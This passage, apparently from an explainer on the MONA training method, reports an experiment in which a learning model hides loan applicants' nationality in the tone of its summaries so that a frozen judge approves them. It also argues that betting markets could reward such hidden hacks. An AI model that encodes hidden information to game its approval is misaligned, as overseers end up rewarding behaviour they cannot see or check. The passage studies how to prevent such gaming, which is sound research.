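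Replacing the prediction with a trial can bring the hack back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The learner again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Each update still covered only one step, but the approval now depended on an outcome the learner could influence. If the overseer ran the whole task and rewarded each step by the final result, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

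The overseer could instead pay for better predictions, for example by setting up a market where people bet on how well each step will turn out. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score and have no reason to say why. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing that she was rewarding the hack. To avoid this, she would need the traders' reasons as well as their forecasts, and she would have to understand those reasons.
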